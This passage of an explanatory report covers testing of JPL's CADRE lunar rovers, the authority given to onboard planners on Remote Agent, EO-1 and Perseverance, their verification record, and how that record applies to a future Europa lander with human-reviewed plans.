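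Rabideau and colleagues relate this weakness to the coordinated attack problem, citing a 1978 text by the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes to attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing the message arrived. The other confirms, but won't attack without knowing the confirmation arrived, and so on.

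No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack if any messenger may be captured. Suppose some exchange could, and take the shortest one that does. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

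CADRE's engineers avoid this problem by assuming that a link to the leader, possibly a slow one, is always available. With such a link, the rovers can start together more easily than they can stop together. The leader sends the drive commands five seconds before the start time, so the rovers can start at the same moment if every command arrives by then. If one doesn't, the leader should notice shortly after the start and abort the other drives. When a failure is unexpected, the leader can't send a stop command in advance, so the other rovers stop only after one message has reached the leader and another has reached them. Rabideau and colleagues suspect that some delay of this kind is unavoidable.

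A design could still limit the delay by having each rover stop whenever it had received nothing from the leader for a few seconds, although the motors' interference might then cause many needless stops. CADRE's elections may have a similar effect, because a rover that loses all contact should elect itself leader within a round or two, which would end the task it received from the old leader. An unreliable link that carries the election messages but delays an abort order would be worse, because the rover could continue until it finished its drive, reached one of its own limits or left its corridor, or until the timer shut it down.

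### Tests on Earth

JPL tested the system in simulators and on two sets of rovers. The development rovers could drive outdoors in the Mars Yard, a test area at JPL, but lacked some of the sensors. The flight rovers, which will go to the Moon, had to stay in a cleanroom.

| Setting | What engineers tested | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | Tasks that start late, run late, end early or fail | Flight software, radios, driving |
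| Rover processors joined by cable | Both experiments with the full flight software | Radio links, driving |
| Development rovers in the Mars Yard | Exploration of areas from 6 by 6 m to 22 by 13 m; formation drives to goals 6 to 20 m away | A fourth machine; temperature and charge sensors |
| Stationary flight rovers in the cleanroom | Runs of over 9 hours with the shutdown timer | Driving |
| Moving flight rovers | Formation drives, including one with a low battery | Rough ground |

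In the simple simulator, engineers tested 22 combinations of a task and an outcome, such as a formation drive that fails or a planning task that runs late. They found several mistakes in the task definitions. The tests were valuable because engineers could repeat them quickly and trigger failures on purpose.

In the Mars Yard, the rovers crossed fields of rocks and craters, sometimes at night under harsh shadows. When one rover could not follow its corridor, the whole team stopped, as intended. The engineers changed the leader at different stages of the experiments. In the cleanroom, the stationary rovers repeatedly shut down and restarted during runs of over nine hours. The software responded correctly to sudden drops in battery charge and to temperature spikes.

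Rossi and de la Croix reported in May 2024 that the flight rovers had also completed a formation drive with the base station as leader. When rovers left the formation, the system replanned and continued. In further tests, the rovers stopped because one rover's battery was too low, and found a way around an unmapped obstacle. Operators started the software but did not intervene, which makes this the closest match to the failed drive described above.

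None of these tests combined all four rovers, rough outdoor ground and real measurements of charge and temperature, and none could reproduce lunar gravity, a vacuum and lunar soil at the same time. Rabideau and colleagues report which behaviors worked, but not how often they failed or how long abort orders took to arrive. The tests are good evidence that the stopping and replanning rules work when messages arrive, but much weaker evidence about how often the rovers would lose coordination over a poor radio link on the Moon.

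### Launch status

JPL has built the rovers, but they have not flown. They are due to travel on IM-3, Intuitive Machines' third lunar lander mission. JPL's mission page still gives 2026 as the arrival year, but NASA's *Moon Base* launch schedule entry lists IM-3 for early 2027, as did Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) on November 14.

Intuitive Machines attributes the mission's rising costs mainly to schedule delays and to waiting for a relay satellite it is building. It plans to launch the satellite on the same rocket as the lander, and its chief executive, Steve Altemus, said in November that the satellite was on track for March or April. The launch date has moved several times. In August 2024, Space Launch Now's *Nova-C IM-3*, a launch tracker's log, gave late 2025 as the earliest date, and two years later it gave the first quarter of 2027.

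## How much authority to give the software, and what earns it

JPL let a planner direct the CADRE rovers but did not let it control the shutdown timer. Any mission that flies such software has to set similar limits on what the software may decide.

### The arguments for and against delegation

The main argument for letting the software decide is that waiting for Earth wastes time that a short mission can't spare. A Europa lander that halted just before a 42-hour communications blackout, for example, would sit idle until contact resumed. Some hazards also develop faster than a signal can reach Earth. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that while the Mars rover Curiosity drives, its software checks the rover's state eight times a second and stops it if it tilts too far. The software makes more than 1,400 of these checks in the three minutes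 or more that a signal takes to travel from Mars to Earth. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (2024) lists other cases, including probes that guided themselves down to asteroids and DART, which guided itself into a collision with one.

Letting software make a decision is harder to justify when the decision could wait. Nobody can repair or replace a distant spacecraft, so a manager may reasonably prefer losing a day to taking a small chance of losing the mission. In the mid-2000s, Freed, Bonasso and colleagues wrote in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that most mission managers considered such software an unacceptable risk and chose not to fly it. The counterargument is that waiting is also risky if the hardware will soon fail. This argument is strong for Europa, where a halted lander keeps draining its battery, but weaker for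 Mars, where a rover that stops can usually recharge and try again the next day.

Engineers also can't test every situation. Perseverance's planner has run about 18 activities per sol, or Martian day. If each could end early, on time, late or in failure, a single sol could unfold in 4¹⁸ ways, or about 69 billion. JPL's main simulator for these tests runs six times faster than real time, so it would take more than 30 million years to try them all. Elaasar, Havelund and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomica*, attribute the difficulty of testing to the same circumstances that make autonomy desirable. Engineers can put simple checks outside the planner. For example, a check that stops a task when the battery reaches its minimum allowed charge works the same way whatever events led there. But such checks cover only the hazards that someone anticipated.

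Finally, operators may be unable to predict what the software will do. JPL's engineers could not always tell why MEXEC had chosen an action in the Europa lander simulations. Operators can run the same planner on Earth to see what it would do in likely cases, but they can't know which case will occur. They can still predict the limits on what it will do. For example, the rover won't start a drive before a certain hour or below a certain battery charge. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage the software could do within those limits.

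Too little trust is also a problem. Hobbs and colleagues warn against both overtrust, when people rely on automation in situations it doesn't suit, and undertrust, when they reject automation that works. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* argues that institutional barriers keep autonomy off planetary missions even after successful flights.

### Timing, targets, movement and irreversible acts

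Spacecraft software can have a lot of authority over one kind of decision and none over another.

| Authority over | Example on Mars | Likely cost of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Perseverance's planner moves an activity | Lost time or energy |
| Science targets | AEGIS, software on several rovers, picks rocks that match scientists' criteria | A wasted observation |
| Movement | A rover chooses its own path around rocks | A stuck or damaged rover |
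| Irreversible acts | A rover drills a core and seals it in a sample tube | A used tube that nobody can replace |

Freed and colleagues suggest expanding the software's authority in small steps. It could first adjust the timing of actions, then change their order, then choose between methods of reaching a goal, and eventually choose which goals to pursue. Each step makes the software's behavior more adaptable and less predictable.

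Irreversible actions call for a stricter standard. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a simulation study of a lunar rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo, includes a rule that the software must verify every condition an irreversible action depends on before taking it. The software may try a reversible action unless it knows that a condition is false, but it may rely on each unverified assumption only once. For example, a rover could drive to a delivery site to check whether it was free, but it couldn't take an irreversible action that relied on the site being free until it had verified this.

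The rule would be difficult to apply on Europa. Perseverance can recharge after a badly timed activity, but the Europa lander can't, so every action there is irreversible to some degree. The lander also can't verify how hard the ice is before it starts digging. Engineers would have to decide how large a permanent loss must be before the strict standard applies.

### Limits on earlier missions

Remote Agent, the first major AI software to fly in space, ran on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. According to Freed and colleagues, it was originally meant to control the spacecraft for the whole mission. Managers reduced this to partial control during two weeks when nothing critical was happening. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reports that Remote Agent ran for about 48 hours in total.

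Before the flight, engineers used a model checker on Remote Agent's executive and found several concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. In flight, an error of the same type, in code the model checker had not covered, froze the executive. The limit on Remote Agent's authority was useful here, because the freeze came when the probe had no critical work to do.

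Managers allowed the science software on Earth Observing-1 to take control only after the satellite had finished its main mission. The software analyzed images on board and changed the observation plan in response. Before the software flew, engineers studied more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the satellite. They enforced safety rules in several layers, from operating procedures through the planner and executive down to the hardware, so one layer could block an error in another. NASA had planned a six-month demonstration, but the software did so well that it ran the satellite until 2017. This long record comes from a satellite in Earth orbit that had already completed its main mission.

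### What Perseverance's planner may do

Perseverance's On Board Planner can start an activity early or late, drop it or reschedule it. It also controls when the rover sleeps, wakes and heats its motors and instruments. Operators provide the activities and their priorities, the hours in which each may run, the minimum battery charge, and rules about which activities must happen before others. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) tells scientists that the software adjusts the timing while they control the content.

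JPL limited what the planner could do, partly to make the planner easier to verify. Engineers considered letting it adjust the length of its commit window but decided that the benefit didn't justify the extra complexity. They also replaced one heating calculation with a lookup table, which helped them prove that the planner always finishes its work (Chien 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). JPL never switched on several other features in the flight software because testing them and preparing operators to use them would have taken more effort than the features were worth.

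### Testing the first release

JPL did most of the testing in spring 2022, more than a year after Perseverance landed. Parjan and Gaines describe how engineers turned the goals of the first release into 154 requirements and checked them through 32 verification activities, each a set of related tests. The engineers mostly used a software simulator, and used real flight computers when they needed more accuracy. They also adapted plans the rover had carried out between sols 100 and 600, and ran them with the planner in control.

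One test concerned dependencies. An activity "finishes" when it ends, whether or not it succeeds. The engineers wrote a plan with five activities:

- A and B had no dependencies.
- C required A to succeed and B to finish.
- D required C either to have finished or to be absent from the schedule.
- E had the same requirement for D.

The planner's initial schedule included C. During the run, the test engineer sent a command that made A fail. The planner then dropped C, because A had not succeeded, but kept D and E, which could still run. If D and E had each required the previous activity to finish, A's failure would have removed all three. The engineers tested this structure because the rover's driving team intended to use it.

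Another test used a plan in which activity B could run if activity X was not scheduled, but X did not exist. Under the specification, the planner must reject B because any condition on a missing activity counts as unmet, although X's absence might seem to satisfy this one. The planner therefore rejects an activity when part of its plan doesn't make sense, even if that means losing an observation.

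The campaign found 57 anomalies, and engineers resolved all of them, some by correcting the code and others by giving operators a new rule. In those cases, the rover's safety depends on operators following the rule. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, which is complicated because the planner has to start warming a motor well before it moves, sometimes while the rover's computer is off.

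Finding 57 anomalies doesn't show how many remain. Chien says the planner has about 56,000 lines of code. For comparison, Chien cites about 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines in the space shuttle's software, which engineers had checked exceptionally thoroughly. The figure for leading software companies is 0.2. At those rates, the planner would still have roughly 6 to 11 defects, though many might never matter.

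### Release in stages and results

| Stage | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|
| First trial on Mars, 2023 | About 30 minutes of dummy activities |
| Second trial | Sleep, heating and communication, still with dummy activities |
| Third trial | A full sol of real work |
| First release, from October 5, 2023 | Start times and durations, with the order of activities fixed |
| Second release, planned for spring 2024 | Order within limits, longer drives, and optional activities when time and energy allow |

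The three trials took place between May and July 2023. JPL also trained more than 150 people, and a planner specialist joined each operations team for about the first six months. Waldram reports that once operators saw the planner saving time and energy without trouble, their priority became lifting the restrictions of the first release.

By September 25, 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien's 2025 talk. In that time, the rover had driven 17.4 km and collected eight rock cores. No anomaly had forced operators to return to the old method, although they used it during a planned break in late 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. If plans were independent trials, having no forced returns in 384 plans would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8% forced returns per plan.

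Waldram counts 25 incident reports related to the new planning system up to January 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six involved failed activities, and a flaw in the planner's flight software at least partly caused two of those failures. Engineers caught far more of the 25 problems on the ground than on the rover.

The evidence for a gain in productivity is weaker. In the first weeks, one drive went 70 meters farther than predicted, which freed a sol for other work. The planner also saved energy, but about 20% of the savings was wasted because the battery had reached its charging limit. The second release included optional activities that could use the surplus. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the number of other activities. Nobody ran the old method for comparison, and operators might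 have fitted in some of those activities anyway.

JPL has also let Curiosity decide when to sleep, as Electronic Specifier's *NASA engineers give Curiosity Rover more autonomy on Mars* reports.

### What the 28% figure measures

Parjan and Gaines use the 28% figure from Curiosity to argue for the planner. That figure compares actual durations with allotted ones, so it doesn't measure how much productivity Curiosity lost or how much more productive a planner would make a rover.

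The study they cite, *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), reports the unused capacity in hours instead. In three science campaigns lasting 19, 24 and 24 sols, Curiosity had enough spare time and energy for another 72, 62 and 70 hours of activity, or between 2.6 and 3.8 hours per sol. The conference version, *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (2017), omits the 28% figure and gives 69 hours for the last campaign. The three campaigns emphasized driving and imaging, so the results may not apply to sampling.

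In the study, the rover's dependence on Earth was a larger problem than overestimated durations. On 41% of Curiosity's sols, operators had to restrict what the rover did because they would not receive its latest data in time to plan the next sol. After a drive, the rover often had to wait for people to choose rocks and a new route. A planner that controls only timing can use the time left when an activity finishes early, but it can't choose the next rock. Recovering more of the lost time would require giving the software authority over targets and movement, where mistakes can have worse consequences.

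### Combining different kinds of evidence

Chien argues that no single method of checking software is enough. Testing can find errors but can't prove that none remain. Expert reviews draw on knowledge that tests don't capture, but they take a lot of work and become impractical as software grows. Formal methods, which mathematically prove properties of a program or search for violations, could in principle cover far more cases. In practice, somebody has to write a precise description of what the software should do, and that description may be wrong. Time, energy and geometry are also hard to represent, and an exhaustive search often takes too much computation.

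So far, missions have relied mainly on testing and reviews, and the formal methods they have used are mostly tools that scan code for common mistakes. Chien expects this approach to become unworkable as autonomous systems grow more complex, and hopes to extend formal and informal methods to checks that run during the mission. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes two such checks. A watchdog monitors the system's confidence and can hand control to a simpler program. A guardrail alters a dangerous command just enough to make it safe, so the spacecraft can continue its mission without entering safe mode.

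Martin Feather and Alessandro Pinto reviewed more than two decades of JPL's research in *Assurance for Autonomy* (2023). They point out that engineers developed their usual assurance practices over decades of spaceflight but have relatively little experience applying them to autonomy. They also stress that everyone involved in a mission, from its proposers to its operators, needs confidence in the software.

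Hobbs and colleagues try to measure that confidence. They propose one nine-level scale for how mature the software is and another for how far people trust it:

| Trust level | Who must find the system acceptable and understandable | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Its designer | In concept, then in performing its task |
| 3–4 | A tester | In tests, then under varied conditions that could cause errors |
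| 5–7 | An operator | In simulation, then a relevant environment, then real operations |
| 8 | An operator | Under varied conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | Under varied conditions |

Comparing software's trust level with its maturity level indicates whether people are overconfident in it or too cautious. By the scales' definitions, Perseverance's planner has reached at least level 7 for trust, but it can't yet reach level 9 for maturity because that requires success on multiple programs. MEXEC's search for the Europa lander might not fully meet even level 2 for trust, since its own engineers sometimes couldn't explain its choices.

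Operators can build trust in software by letting it choose an action without carrying it out, then comparing its choice with their own. JPL did this with AEGIS, letting it perform more and more of the steps until it took an observation itself.

### AI-planned drives on Mars

JPL used a similar separation in December 2025, when Anthropic's Claude, a generative AI model running on Earth, used orbital images and terrain data to propose routes for two of Perseverance's drives. Engineers reviewed the routes and tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. NASA reported that the rover drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

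The model therefore had no authority over the rover. If it had proposed a route into deep sand, the engineers could have rejected it. By contrast, the rover acts on new schedules from the On Board Planner without anyone reviewing them first. The December drives are evidence that the model can propose usable routes, but not that it could safely control a rover without review.

### Applying the Mars record to Europa

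Perseverance's planner is the best evidence JPL has that an onboard planner can run a surface mission for years. But its engineers tested it with more than a year of data from that rover on Mars, and knew how long the rover's drives took and how its motors warmed up. The first Europa lander would arrive without such data. A 30-day mission there would be shorter than the trials on Mars that preceded the planner's first release.

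The Europa lander's planner would also have more authority than Perseverance's, which arranges activities that people have chosen. The lander's planner would choose where and how to dig and decide how to use the battery's energy. Operators could return Perseverance to the old method with some loss of productivity. On Europa, the equivalent would be waiting for instructions from Earth, which the lander could do only a few times. According to *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators*, no spacecraft is known to have run itself from end to end in deep space for long periods while interacting with a complex environment.

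Some of the work carries over to a Europa lander. MEXEC would use the same timeline library there, which has been tested by years of use on Mars. Engineers could reuse the dependency tests, and they could give the simulated lander wrong estimates of digging time and energy to find out when its plans fail.

A lander could also go through a short version of the staged release. During its first period of contact, it could send each proposed plan to Earth and wait for approval before digging. This would take at most about 6% of a 30-day mission, and operators would see how the planner handled real ice before the first blackout.
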